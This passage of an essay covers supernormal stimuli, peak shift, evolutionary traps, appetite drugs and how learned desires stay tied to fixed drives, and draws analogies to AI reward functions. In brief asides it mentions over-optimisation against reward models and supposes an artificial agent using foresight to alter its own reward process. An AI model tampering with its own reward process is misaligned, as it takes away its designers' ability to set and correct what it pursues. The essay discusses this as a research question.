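Experiments with eggs come closer to measuring a preference, because the bird has to choose. Many ground-nesting birds retrieve eggs that have rolled out of the nest. Baerends and Drent used this behaviour to test herring gulls, placing two dummy eggs on the rim of a nest to see which the gull preferred. Ghirlanda and Enquist report in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that the gulls consistently chose the lighter of two greys but did not reliably prefer a pure white egg to darker ones. In an earlier experiment, ringed plovers, which lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles, preferred white dummies with black speckles to normal eggs.

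Size has a similar effect. Tinbergen's best-known example is an oystercatcher that tried to sit on a giant egg instead of its own. Ross-Smith's review lists herring gulls, greylag geese and pied flycatchers as other birds with exaggerated preferences for certain egg sizes or colours. A bird that abandons its own eggs for a dummy greatly reduces its reproductive fitness. But a wild bird would rarely face this choice unless another animal had evolved to exploit the bird, as cuckoos have.

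A drive can ignore information that the animal has. Male grayling butterflies chased models of females equally readily whatever their colour, and Tinbergen long assumed that they were colour-blind. But when he tested them while they were looking for flowers, they strongly preferred yellow and blue. They could evidently see colour but did not use it when responding to females. A better model of the world may therefore not by itself make a drive more accurate, because the drive may not be connected to the information it needs, even if the model already contains it.

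The biologist Dietrich Magnus studied another butterfly, the silver-washed fritillary. A female's wings flash as she flies, and Magnus found that males responded more strongly when he made the flashes faster than a real female's. By the usual textbook account, their interest kept rising until the flashes were too fast for their eyes to resolve. If so, the upper limit came from the males' eyesight rather than from the preference itself.

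Animals sometimes prefer a feature that no member of their species has. Ross-Smith describes a frog, *Physalaemus coloradorum*, whose females prefer mating calls that end in an extra sound their own males never make. Female least auklets, which are small seabirds, prefer males with artificial crests like those of related species. Another party could exploit such a preference, even if none has yet done so.

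### What selection leaves open

Natural selection can shape a response only to things that animals meet. The psychologist John Staddon uses this to explain supernormal stimuli in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (1975), arguing that they arise where selection has acted in only one direction.

Suppose a gull's eggs are between 65 and 75 mm long, and the other rounded objects near its nest are all smaller pebbles. One gull inherits the rule "the longer the better". Another inherits a rule under which attraction peaks at 70 mm and falls on either side. Both gulls ignore the pebbles and sit on their eggs, so they raise about the same number of chicks. Selection therefore doesn't favour the second rule until 150 mm eggs start to appear, which the first gull would prefer to its own.

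Selection may even favour the first rule slightly. A gull sees its eggs in poor light and from odd angles, so it sometimes misjudges their length. A gull following the second rule likes a 75 mm egg less than it should if it mistakes the egg for an 80 mm one, while a gull following the first rule never rejects an egg because it overestimated the length. Preferring something larger than any real egg is a good way to avoid the wrong objects, as long as those objects are all smaller than real eggs.

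This explains why an exaggerated preference can survive, but not why animals develop one. Selection would not act against a gull that ignored anything over 75 mm either. To explain why the response so often rises instead of falling, we need to know how nervous systems handle unfamiliar stimuli.

### Peak shift

Psychologists found a similar effect in learned behaviour. In a 1959 experiment by Hanson, pigeons got food for pecking a key when it was lit at a wavelength of 550 nanometres, but not when it was lit at a second, nearby wavelength. In later tests with other wavelengths, the pigeons pecked most at one on the opposite side of 550 from the unrewarded wavelength. Psychologists call this *peak shift*. The closer the unrewarded wavelength had been to 550, the further the peak moved from 550.

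The traditional explanation, from Kenneth Spence and Clark Hull, is that the animal learns two tendencies, to approach the rewarded stimulus and to avoid the unrewarded one. Each spreads to similar stimuli in a bell-shaped curve, and the animal's response is the difference between them. Suppose the rewarded light is at 550 and the unrewarded one at 560, the curves have a standard deviation of 10, and avoidance is 80% as strong as approach:

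response = exp[−(x − 550)² / 200] − 0.8 × exp[−(x − 560)² / 200].

| Wavelength x | Approach | Avoidance | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 530 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 540 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 545 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| 550 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 560 | 0.61 | 0.80 | −0.19 |

Approach is strongest at 550 nm. But moving from 550 to 545 nm reduces approach by only 0.12 and avoidance by 0.23, so the pigeon responds more strongly at 545 nm, a colour that has never brought it food. Its response peaks between 545 and 546 nm. If the unrewarded light had been at 590 nm instead, avoidance would have subtracted almost nothing at 550 nm, and the peak would not have visibly moved.

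An inborn response can go wrong in the same way, except that the examples come from evolution. For the plover, the rewarded stimulus is a speckled egg and the unrewarded one is the sandy ground around it. Some areas of the egg are lighter than the sand and others are darker. A white egg with black speckles differs from the sand in the same ways, but more strongly. Ghirlanda and Enquist propose this interpretation but call it provisional because the experimenters did not test other dummy eggs.

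### Why some preferences have a peak and others keep rising

The two bell curves explain Hanson's pigeons but not Magnus's butterflies. Ghirlanda and Enquist point out that no combination of bell curves produces a response that keeps rising. They start instead from the sense organs. A stimulus activates each receptor cell to some degree between 0 and 1, and the overlap between two stimuli a and b is

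a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ.

Animals should respond most strongly to a new stimulus s when it overlaps a lot with the rewarded stimulus, s⁺, and little with the unrewarded one, s⁻. So they rank stimuli by

D(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻.

In a hypothetical eye with two receptors, the rewarded light activates them at 0.6 and 0.4, and a dimmer, unrewarded light activates them at 0.3 and 0.4. The second receptor responds equally to both lights, so it cancels out, and D is 0.3 times the activity of the first. D is therefore 0.09 for the unrewarded light and 0.18 for the rewarded one. For a light bright enough to drive the first receptor to its maximum of 1, D is 0.30, even though the animal has never seen that light. Under this rule, the response keeps rising with the first receptor's activity until that receptor reaches its maximum.

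Changing the colour of a light makes some receptors less active and others more active, while the total activity stays roughly the same. Beyond some point, a further change reduces the overlap with the rewarded colour faster than the overlap with the unrewarded one, so the response peaks and then falls.

An experiment with rats confirms that animals can learn to respond more to either higher or lower intensity. Huff and colleagues rewarded one group for responding to a noise of 87 decibels but not to one of 78, and did the reverse with another group. In both groups, the response increased as the noise level moved from the unrewarded level towards the rewarded one. An animal that has learned to prefer quiet may therefore respond most to a sound quieter than any in its training.

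Ghirlanda and Enquist acknowledge that the overlap rule has its own gaps. It predicts how animals will rank stimuli but not exactly how strongly they will respond. It does not easily explain why animals respond to tilted lines much as they do to colours, although every line crosses the same small area in the middle. It also assumes that animals judge new things by their resemblance to old ones. An animal that understood what an egg is for could reject a giant dummy egg for reasons other than resemblance.

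### Simulated networks and hidden preferences

In the early 1990s, Anthony Arak and Magnus Enquist used simulated nervous systems to look for such biases. Their networks received a pattern on a small artificial retina and produced a single response. Simulated selection favoured networks that responded to the right patterns and ignored the wrong ones. The surviving networks responded even more strongly to some patterns that had not been used during selection.

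Arak and Enquist called these responses "hidden preferences" because they have no effect until a suitable stimulus appears. They can then shape how signals evolve. If females already respond more to tails longer than any male has, a male with a slightly longer tail will have an advantage, even if females can learn nothing useful about him from it. Ross-Smith notes that the preference need not have been useful in its own right.

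Critics, including Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford, objected that such networks are much too simple to represent an animal's brain. This objection is important for fixed drives in growing agents because, if exaggerated preferences come from having very few connections, they might disappear as the evaluating system gets larger. The overlap rule weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The rule produces the same biases from receptor responses alone, without a network, but it is also a simple evaluator.

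Another possible explanation, besides hidden preferences, is that a species reuses a preference that evolved for something else. Females of several fish species prefer red mates, even in species whose males are not red. The usual suggestion is that the preference for red evolved for finding food rich in carotenoids, which animals need but cannot make. Ross-Smith's idea about worms is an explanation of this kind. A reused preference would have a limit if the original one did, so the gull chick's response to a rod might depend on the size of worm it can swallow.

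### Where the rise ends

Making the rod thicker or adding stripes increases pecking only up to a point. Ross-Smith showed rods of seven thicknesses to 54 chicks, this time ones that had hatched in their parents' nests. They averaged 13.3 pecks at a rod 1 mm thick, 18.6 at rods of 3 and 4.5 mm, and 15.7 at one of 12 mm. Stripes 2 or 3 mm wide generally drew the most pecks. When chicks could choose between a rod with three stripes and a plain one, they pecked the striped rod about 14 to 16 times and the plain one at most 3 times. But they did not consistently prefer a rod striped along its whole length to one with three stripes.

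Some of this levelling off may reflect how fast chicks can peck more than what they prefer. In the second feature experiment, several models drew about 20 pecks, as if the chicks had reached their limit. A choice between two objects avoids this problem, so the result with the fully striped rods is better evidence that the response to stripes really levels off.

In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed studies of insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals and found two general patterns. When a stimulus changes in intensity, the response often keeps rising, and some new stimuli draw considerably stronger responses than familiar ones. When the change only rearranges the stimulation, as with colour, the response peaks close to the familiar stimulus and is not much higher there. Preferences therefore usually have a direction, but many level off or reverse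 not far beyond the natural range.

By this account, the sweet drive in the worked example is a response to intensity. More sugar activates the same receptors more strongly, so we should expect the response to rise until the receptors reach their limit. This would cap the response, but at a level set by the receptors' chemistry rather than by how much sugar harms the rest of the body.

Even a modest peak can also do harm when an animal has to choose between two objects, because the animal picks the more attractive one however small the difference. A gull could lose its whole clutch by choosing a dummy egg only 5% more attractive than a real one. The height of the peak matters more when the animal has to work for the stimulus or give up something else it wants. A chick would make very little extra effort for a rod that was only slightly more attractive than a parent's bill.

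Harm to the responding animal may also limit how far signals evolve. Adult gulls have not evolved white stripes, even though these seem to make chicks peck more. Ross-Smith suggests that overexcited chicks would waste energy and might fail to switch from the bill to the food. The red patch also varies with an adult's condition, so it gives other adults information that white stripes might not. Parents gain nothing by exploiting their own chicks, so they have a reason to limit their signals that food companies and cuckoos lack.

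### Learned preferences share the flaw

Ghirlanda and Enquist's most important finding for growing agents is that it makes little difference whether a response is inborn or learned. They find no difference in principle between peak shift, which psychologists study in trained animals, and responses to supernormal stimuli, which biologists study in wild ones. Male zebra finches, for instance, learn to recognise females from their parents' appearance, and come to prefer females whose bill colour differs from their father's even more than their mother's does.

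Such responses are a problem for the hope that learned values will keep a drive under control. Suppose Turner and Pope's litter robot learned to value crisp packets because it was rewarded for them and not for fallen leaves. It may prefer something shinier than any crisp packet, and ignore dull litter to chase it. The flaw would be in the learned value function, and the robot itself would have no way of noticing it. Byrnes made a similar prediction about LeCun's frozen cost module, and engineers have met a related problem when they optimise too hard against artificial reward models.

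A learned preference does have the advantage that experience can correct it. The woman at the bakery may have learned that rich pastries are good and dry ones are bad, and so expect too much of the richest pastry in the window. If her drive gives that pastry a poor score, one bite will lower her estimate. But the drive can't correct an error it shares. If it also scores richer food higher, however rich the food is, the bite will confirm her mistake.

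More precise learning may reduce the exaggeration too. Baddeley, Osorio and Jones (2007) trained young chickens to tell a rewarded colour from an unrewarded one. Peak shift was smaller in chicks that had learned to separate very similar colours than in those that had learned an easier distinction, which is the opposite of what the two bell curves predict and of what Hanson found in pigeons. One possible reason is that learning a fine distinction teaches an animal to attend to small differences, so it no longer mistakes a colour slightly beyond the rewarded one for the rewarded one. If so, agents that keep learning might become less prone to exaggeration, but the study varied the difficulty of the task rather than the ability of the chicks. To show that more capable animals are less prone to exaggeration, researchers would need to give the same task to better and worse learners.

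## Whether better learners escape the traps set by their drives

A gull that abandons its clutch for a giant dummy egg sits on an egg that will never hatch. If the gull could work out why it didn't hatch, it might choose its own eggs next time, and its preference for large eggs would do less harm. Turner, Pope and Deirdre Barrett all expect something like this of agents that understand the world better. Whether it happens is a practical question for conservation biologists, because people keep changing the environments in which animals' preferences evolved.

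### Beetles on beer bottles

An *evolutionary trap* occurs when a changed environment leads animals to prefer what harms them. According to *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019), a biologist demonstrating one has to show that animals prefer an option to the alternatives and that those choosing it survive less well or raise fewer young. If the animals merely fail to tell a bad option from a good one, they are in a milder "equal-preference" trap.

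In a famous case, male giant jewel beetles in Australia tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The males look for females that are large, reddish brown and bumpy, and some Australian beer bottles were brown with bumps around the base. After finding males on the bottles, the entomologists Gwynne and Rentz set out four more on open ground. According to their account, quoted in KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, six males mounted them, and none left until the researchers pulled him off. Another male held on to a bottle while ants bit his genitals.

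Robertson and Blumstein add that the males ignored fertile females nearby, which is good evidence that they preferred the bottles. The males presumably fathered fewer offspring as a result, though a half-hour test could not show how many fewer. They did not learn to avoid the bottles, and went back to females only after the manufacturer removed the bumps.

Robertson and Blumstein found 43 papers with clear evidence of traps, covering 100 species. About half of these species are threatened with extinction, compared with 12% of all birds and 41% of amphibians. Robertson and Blumstein acknowledge that the difference may arise partly because biologists prefer to study rare animals. But at least one trap wiped out a whole population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies.

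In many of these cases a cue triggers an action, and it is unclear whether the animal evaluates anything as good or bad, so the cases test the argument about drives only loosely. But they do show what happens when the world changes, an inborn response stays the same and the animal is free to learn.

### What an animal needs in order to learn its way out

Almost all animals can learn, but Greggor, Trimmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* that they often fail to learn their way out of these traps. To escape, an animal has to notice a cue, respond to it, experience the result and then change its behaviour, and the process can fail at any of these steps. Fathead minnows in muddy water, for example, cannot see a new predator well enough to learn about it.

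Some mistakes kill the animal, and others involve a choice it makes only once. Even when it gets another chance, the result may come too late for it to learn from. A frog usually leaves the pond after laying her eggs, so she never finds out that the pond dried up and her tadpoles died. An animal whose food has always varied in quality may also treat a series of bad meals as bad luck.

Avoidance causes a different problem, because an animal that stays away from a safe new habitat gets no evidence that it is safe. Byrnes uses the same strategy to stay away from cigarettes, but refusing to try something preserves a mistaken belief as well as a correct one.

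A simple calculation shows how little quick learning helps when mistakes are deadly. Suppose that each meal of a poisonous prey kills the animal with probability k, and that a survivor learns to avoid it with probability t. If the animal keeps eating the prey until it either dies or learns, the chance that it learns in time is

(1 − k)t / [k + (1 − k)t].

| Chance that a meal is fatal | Slower learner (t = 0.5) | Perfect learner (t = 1) |
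| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 10% | 82% | 90% |

When nine meals in ten are fatal, even an animal that learns from a single experience has only a 10% chance of surviving to use the lesson. It could do better only by predicting the danger before the first bite, perhaps after watching another animal die. The ability to make such predictions is an advantage of a good world model over fast trial and error, but most animals in the field studies had no such warning.

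### Crocodiles, quolls and toads

Cane toads in Australia have provided a large test of what a warning can do. People introduced the toads in 1935 to control pests, and they have spread across the tropical north. Most native predators did not evolve with the toads' poison, and they die within minutes of trying to eat an adult.

Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024), in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, gave freshwater crocodiles a safer way to learn to avoid poisonous toads. They cut the poisonous parts off dead toads, injected the rest with a chemical that causes nausea, and hung 2,395 of these baits over the water in four river gorges. Crocodiles took 92% of the toad baits on the first night and 51% on the fifth. At one isolated waterhole, they still took 76% of the chicken baits on the last night but only 26% of the toad baits, so they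 were not avoiding the toads simply because they were full.

The numbers of dead crocodiles at one baited site and at the only unbaited site are below. Percentages are of the estimated local population.

| Year | Danggu, baited in late 2021 | Roundwater, never baited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 60 (33%) | no figure |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 | 12, of which 3 after baiting | 8 (40%) |
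| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

Ward-Fear and colleagues report that baiting immediately reduced deaths at Danggu by 95%, but they compare the whole of 2020 with only the last part of the 2021 season. Nine of the 12 deaths in 2021 came before the baiting ended, so the death rate had probably already begun to fall. Over the full 2022 season, the death rate was about a third of the 2020 rate, while deaths at Roundwater stayed high. This is still an impressive result, although it depends on a single small control site and the researchers could not follow individual crocodiles.

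Crocodiles can also come to avoid toads without this help. *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* reports that crocodiles in populations that had lived alongside toads generally refused toad baits, and that this aversion had developed in less than eight years. Some may have learned from a small toad that made them ill. It is also possible that the crocodiles most inclined to eat toads had died.

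O'Donnell et al. (2010) fed 31 young northern quolls, which are small carnivorous marsupials, a dead toad containing a drug that causes nausea. They then released these quolls with radio collars, alongside 31 untrained ones. The trained quolls survived up to five times longer, according to Scientific American's *Don't eat that*.

A later attempt to train wild quolls with baits had the opposite result. In *Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level* (Indigo, 2023), quoll numbers fell by 65% in four untreated populations and by 94% in the three treated ones. Most trained quolls lost their aversion within 120 days. Indigo also suggests that the treated populations may have differed from the others to begin with, since the researchers did not assign the sites at random, and that the dose may have been too low. If it was too weak to cause nausea, the baits could even have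 taught quolls that toads were good to eat.

Where training worked, it depended on nausea, which is itself a fixed drive. A predator ate the toad out of appetite, felt sick, and learned to connect the two. Without the nausea, even a better learner would have had no bad experience to learn from.

### Learning that makes the trap worse

Seabirds that follow fishing boats get a lot of food for little flying. Greggor and colleagues report that gannets learn to do this, although the discarded fish is poor food for their chicks. To escape the trap, a gannet would have to learn to avoid something that keeps rewarding it. The parent's hunger goes away after each meal, and it feels nothing from which it could learn that the chick needed better food.

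The same problem appears in a laboratory experiment on *Telenomus podisi*, a tiny North American wasp that lays its eggs inside stink bug eggs. The wasp readily uses the eggs of an invasive Asian stink bug, but its young rarely survive in them. For *Learning can be detrimental for a parasitic wasp*, Bertoldi, Rondoni and colleagues (2021) let some wasps lay in the invasive bug's eggs, then released them an hour later on paper where one of these bugs had walked. These wasps stayed longer and returned to the bug's chemical trail more often than wasps that had never laid an egg.

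Laying the egg seems to be the wasp's reward. She leaves before her young fail to develop, so she learns to spend more time on a host that is useless to them. Even experienced wasps still responded more strongly to their native host, and Bertoldi and colleagues measured the wasps' searching, not the number of offspring they lost. But this is a clear case of an animal learning from the reward its drive provides and doing worse as a result.

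Red-necked grebes, waterbirds that breed on fish ponds in eastern Poland, show that an animal can also learn the right lesson and still not benefit. Some ponds look attractive in spring because they contain fish that adults can eat, but by the time the eggs hatch, the fish have grown too large for the chicks. Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy*, followed 53 marked birds or pairs from year to year. Birds that had nested on a bad pond moved in 33 of 40 cases, while those on good ponds moved in 12 of 53.

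The grebes had evidently noticed what went wrong, and they chose their next pond sensibly. In 25 of the 33 moves they went to a pond that had been good the year before, often after visiting it. But fish farmers changed the stock in many ponds between seasons, so a good pond could be bad by the time the grebes moved in. Birds from bad ponds were more likely than birds from good ones to choose badly the following year. Moving did not measurably improve breeding success compared with staying.

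The grebes' problem was their world model, which predicted that next year's ponds would resemble last year's. A bird that understood fish farming could have avoided the trap without any change to its drives. This case is therefore more encouraging than the wasp's for agents whose world models grow.

Some animals learn about new dangers quickly. *Biological invasions viewed through the lens of evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Shah and Sosa, 2007) reports that tadpoles learned to recognise the cues of an unfamiliar predator within a few days.

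The evidence from the herring gull's relatives is more ambiguous. The striped rod's advantage grew among Ross-Smith's chicks, possibly because experience strengthens an exaggerated preference. But the chicks had no real bill to compare the rod with, and better coordination or greater hunger could also have increased pecking most at the model they already found most exciting. Separating these explanations would require varying the chicks' experience while keeping their age and hunger the same.

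### Cuckoos and the cost of a wrong lesson

Brood parasites such as cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the young. The parasites exploit the hosts' drive to feed their chicks, and can evolve new tricks as the hosts get better at resisting the old ones. A young common cuckoo in a reed warbler's nest calls so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers.

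Many hosts have become good at recognising eggs. They learn what their own eggs look like, often from their first clutch, and throw out any that differ. As Greggor and colleagues point out, a bird suffers badly if it accepts every egg that roughly resembles its own, so hosts may respond to small details of size and shell pattern. Yet a warbler that rejects a slightly unusual egg will still feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size.

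In 1993 the zoologist Arnon Lotem proposed that learning to recognise chicks would do hosts of the common cuckoo more harm than good. A young cuckoo pushes everything else out of the nest soon after hatching, so a pair whose first nest is taken over sees no chicks of its own. Birds that learned from this experience would treat the cuckoo as their own offspring and reject their real young for the rest of their lives. The problem is less severe with eggs, because the host's own eggs usually lie beside the cuckoo's.

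Suppose a pair of birds nests five times and a cuckoo takes over one nest in five. A pair that accepts every chick raises its own brood four times on average.

Now suppose pairs learn from their first brood. Four-fifths of them see their own chicks first, and can later abandon a nest with a cuckoo in it early enough to recover half the value of a brood by nesting again. Each of their four later nests is then worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 broods. The other fifth learn from a cuckoo and never raise young of their own. The average is

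0.8 × (1 + 4 × 0.9) = 3.68 broods,

which is less than the 4 broods of pairs that learn nothing. Changing the number of nests or the rate of parasitism does not reverse the result. On average, misinformed pairs reject exactly as many broods of their own as well-informed pairs detect cuckoos. Each rejection costs a full brood, whereas each detection saves only part of one.

Not every host fits this account. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandon about two in five of the nests in which a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo is the only chick, so some birds can recognise the intruder. The argument also applies to a bird that learns by fixing on whatever it sees first. A bird that understood where cuckoos come from could discount a misleading first brood. Modest learning can therefore be worse than none, even if much better understanding would help.

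### Do bigger brains help?

If learning usually protects animals, species with large brains should cope better with new environments. Biologists call this the *cognitive buffer hypothesis*, and *Brain size predicts bees' tolerance to urban environments* supports it for bees in cities. In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) compared the skull cavities of 291 living mammal species with those of 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when the climate changed rapidly and human hunters spread across the world.

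At a given body size, the survivors had brains 83% larger on average. The difference fell to 53% when the analysis accounted for each species' order, or broad group, and to 14% when it accounted for the full family tree. Much of the original gap therefore reflects which groups died out. Giant sloths, giant relatives of the armadillo and giant marsupials all had small brains for their size. They also lived largely in South America and Australia, where animals had never encountered human hunters. Brain size still improved predictions of which species died out, but body size was more important.

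Among mammals alive today, by contrast, larger brains seem to go with a higher risk of extinction. Gonzalez-Voyer, Gonzalez-Suarez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, attribute this to large-brained animals' tendency to mature late and breed slowly. Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* describes a separate analysis of several hundred species, in which Abelson also found that those with relatively large brains were more likely to be endangered, especially among small animals.

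These results can all be true, since the large animals least able to cope may have died out thousands of years ago, leaving slow breeding as the greater danger now. Cleverness also does not fully explain which species establish themselves in new places. In *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success*, relative brain size did not predict which parrots had established breeding populations in the United States, but time since introduction did.

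Brain size is a poor measure of modelling capacity, and extinction has many causes besides traps. Greggor and colleagues conclude that learning ability alone is a weak guide to which animals will escape, and give a very clever species as an example. Humans remain vulnerable to sugar and fat.

### People who know what they are eating

Human knowledge has grown enormously in a few hundred years, while natural selection has had little time to change our drives. Nutrition science, food labels and public health campaigns have all expanded since 1990. According to the World Health Organization, the worldwide rate of adult obesity more than doubled over roughly the same period.

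Many changes besides food could have contributed, so controlled trials are more informative. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health reported on 20 adults who lived in a hospital ward for four weeks. The participants got *ultra-processed* food, meaning industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives, for two weeks and minimally processed food for another two. The researchers matched the calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre in the meals they offered, and let participants eat as much as they wanted. Participants ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, whereas they lost 0.9 kg on the other diet.

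A longer trial at University College London, published in 2025, found a smaller difference. Samuel Dicken and colleagues gave 55 overweight adults each type of diet for eight weeks, this time choosing foods that met the British government's guidelines for healthy eating. People lost weight on both diets, about 2% of their body weight on minimally processed food and 1% on ultra-processed food. The food's contents therefore matter as well as how it was made, and choosing processed foods carefully can avoid much of the harm. In another 2025 trial, University of Copenhagen researchers fed 43 young men set amounts of food. The men gained about a kilogram more fat on the ultra-processed diet than on an unprocessed one with the same calories, so overeating may not be the only problem.

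These trials measured weight and body fat over weeks, which bear much more directly on health than on reproductive fitness. Because the researchers decided what food everyone was offered, the trials measured the effect of the food itself and could not show whether better-informed people would have chosen something else.

### Is overeating really a response to a supernormal stimulus?

A fair objection to the candy-bar argument is that people may overeat because of how the body controls appetite, not because they find sweeter or fattier food more attractive. Hall's trial supports this objection, since people rated the two diets about equally pleasant but ate far more of one. They also ate that diet faster, so they may have finished a large meal before their bodies registered how much they had eaten.

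If so, the gull and its dummy egg are a misleading comparison. The gull chooses the dummy because it prefers it, while Hall's volunteers may just have stopped eating too late. This weakens the claim that sweetness is a supernormal stimulus, but a fixed drive could still be at fault. Satiety is also a fixed drive, and food technology can take it outside the conditions in which it evolved. In the earlier worked example, the cap on the drive would be in the wrong place, so the agent would like sweet food no more than before but would keep eating past the point where eating did it good.

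This affects the remedy, however, because Barrett's advice to recognise the plaster egg depends on people being able to notice an unusually strong attraction. There is no obvious sign to notice when someone eats a few hundred calories too many of ordinary-looking food that they like no more than usual.

### Whether knowing better helps

Information about food changes what people choose, but usually by very little. A 2025 review by Cochrane, which combines the results of health studies, found that calorie labels on menus and shelves reduced the energy in people's selections by 1.8% on average, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. Labels are only a small addition to a person's world model, and a full understanding of nutrition might have a much larger effect.

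People who score higher on intelligence tests when young tend to be slimmer as adults, but they also tend to come from richer families. In 2023 Liam Wright, Neil Davies and David Bann therefore compared siblings in four American studies. Between families, people at the 75th percentile of cognitive ability had a body mass index almost one point lower than people at the 25th, or roughly 3 kg for an adult of average height. Between siblings, the same difference in ability went with a gap of only 0.06 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Test scores are not the same as modelling capacity, but if cleverness protected people much from overeating, the higher-scoring siblings should have been slimmer too.

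Smoking is a much better example of knowledge helping people resist a drive. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's report on the dangers of tobacco, and about 11% do now. Taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free workplaces also contributed, though governments adopted these largely because of what scientists had learned. But smokers can quit entirely, while nobody can give up food, and a person who has eaten well all day still has to decide when to stop at dinner.

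### Changing the drive instead

Semaglutide, a newer appetite drug sold for weight loss as Wegovy, imitates a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. People taking it feel full sooner and often think about food less. The drug gives them no new information about food, so it mostly weakens the drive to eat and leaves their world model unchanged.

In a 2021 trial of 1,961 adults who were overweight or obese, those taking semaglutide lost 14.9% of their body weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4% for those on a placebo. Both groups received the same regular advice on diet and exercise, so the difference of 12.5 percentage points is a fair estimate of the effect of altering appetite. That difference is about five times the placebo group's total loss.

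Some of the participants were followed for a year after both the drug and the advice stopped, and they regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost. They presumably remembered what they had learned about nutrition, but their appetite had returned. Losing weight itself tends to increase hunger, so their appetite may have been stronger than before the trial. This is strong evidence that, at least for eating, the setting of the drive matters more than ordinary dietary knowledge.

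Yet the drugs exist because of human knowledge. Researchers discovered the hormone, worked out what it does and designed a longer-lasting version. A patient who takes it foresees what their appetite would otherwise lead them to do and changes that appetite in advance. The decision turns out well because the patient also wants to be healthy. An artificial agent could use the same foresight to alter its own reward process, and the change might be an improvement or a disaster by its designers' standard.

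### Who gets to use the knowledge

Human knowledge also produced the foods that people need help resisting. Food companies can make many versions of a product and measure which one people like most, rather than wait for a lucky discovery such as sucralose. In *Salt Sugar Fat* (2013), the journalist Michael Moss describes how the consultant Howard Moskowitz helped develop a new flavour of Dr Pepper by testing 61 slightly different formulas in thousands of tastings to find the "bliss point", the amount of sugar that people enjoy most.

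The bliss point, the amount of sugar people enjoy most, confirms that the drive for sweetness has a peak, at least within a particular drink. But this peak offers limited protection from other people, because a company can sweeten a drink to exactly that point, and that much sugar may not be healthy.

A company that makes such products needs to find a good formula only once and can then sell it to millions of people, most of whom know nothing about how it was developed. Each customer has to resist the product often several times a week, and sometimes when tired or hungry. The company also earns money from its knowledge, whereas a customer who learns to resist gains only better health, many years later. A society's knowledge can therefore make its members easier to exploit even if all of them become better informed.

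People can sometimes overcome the seller's advantage by acting together on what they know. When the British government announced a tax on sugary drinks in 2016, many manufacturers reduced the sugar in their products before it took effect two years later. Their customers then consumed less sugar from the same drinks without having to learn or resist anything, just as changing the bottle was enough to help the jewel beetles.

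## Whether learned desires keep following the drive

People who went on buying these drinks recognised them by brand. Their liking for sweetness is inborn, but they had to learn to want a particular brand of lemonade, which no gene could specify. A drive receives only crude signals, such as the activity of taste cells, yet people come to want things as remote from their senses as a pension or a fair trial. Something has to connect these desires to the drive, and keep them connected as a person's concepts multiply and change. Learned desires will keep following the drive, including its errors, as long as that connection holds. If it fails, they could end up better or worse than the drive, and it will be harder to predict which.

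### Concepts without an address

Turner explains the difficulty in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees, and plan to write a reward function that counts the trees represented inside the trained network. They cannot write this function before training because they don't know which parts of the network will come to represent trees. Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle. A concept such as death forms through learning, in no predictable place in the cortex, so genes cannot specify a circuit that makes people afraid when they think about death. Genes can easily specify a circuit connected to the eye, where the nerve cells are in known positions, which explains how a reaction to a cute face can be inborn.

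Concepts might end up in similar places in everyone's brain, because every brain learns edges first, then shapes, then people. Turner replies that people born blind have very differently organised brains, yet they care about others too. He estimated a 4% chance that genes can directly reach several interesting mental events, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

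The argument is stronger against a direct connection than an indirect one. A commenter on Turner's essay suggests that genes could specify a concept by rough examples, and the brain could then look for cells that respond to all of them. Another says that the circuits for hunger and danger are much older than the cortex, which learns to predict their signals. This would explain why just thinking about an armed stranger can make someone's heart race. Turner agrees that he should have discussed this, but asks for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts. Pope doubts that fear of death needs any special connection, because children often have to be told that death is bad, and anyone who cares about other things can see that dying would end those things.

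Byrnes calls this the *symbol grounding problem* and thinks evolution solved it with teaching signals. In the fear of spiders, for example, an inborn brainstem circuit reacts to small skittering shapes, and a learned predictor learns which patterns in the cortex tend to accompany that reaction, so the genes don't have to locate the concept "spider". In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes acknowledges that it is also possible that no such solution exists and the cortex does not learn from scratch. He and Turner agree that genes must work indirectly, but Byrnes expects to find dedicated circuits for particular social instincts, while Turner puts more weight on simple rewards and a general learning process.

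### Rats and the salty lever

The best experimental evidence linking a drive to a learned cue comes from a study of salt appetite. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into their mouths. When one metal lever slid out of the wall, a rat got a salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

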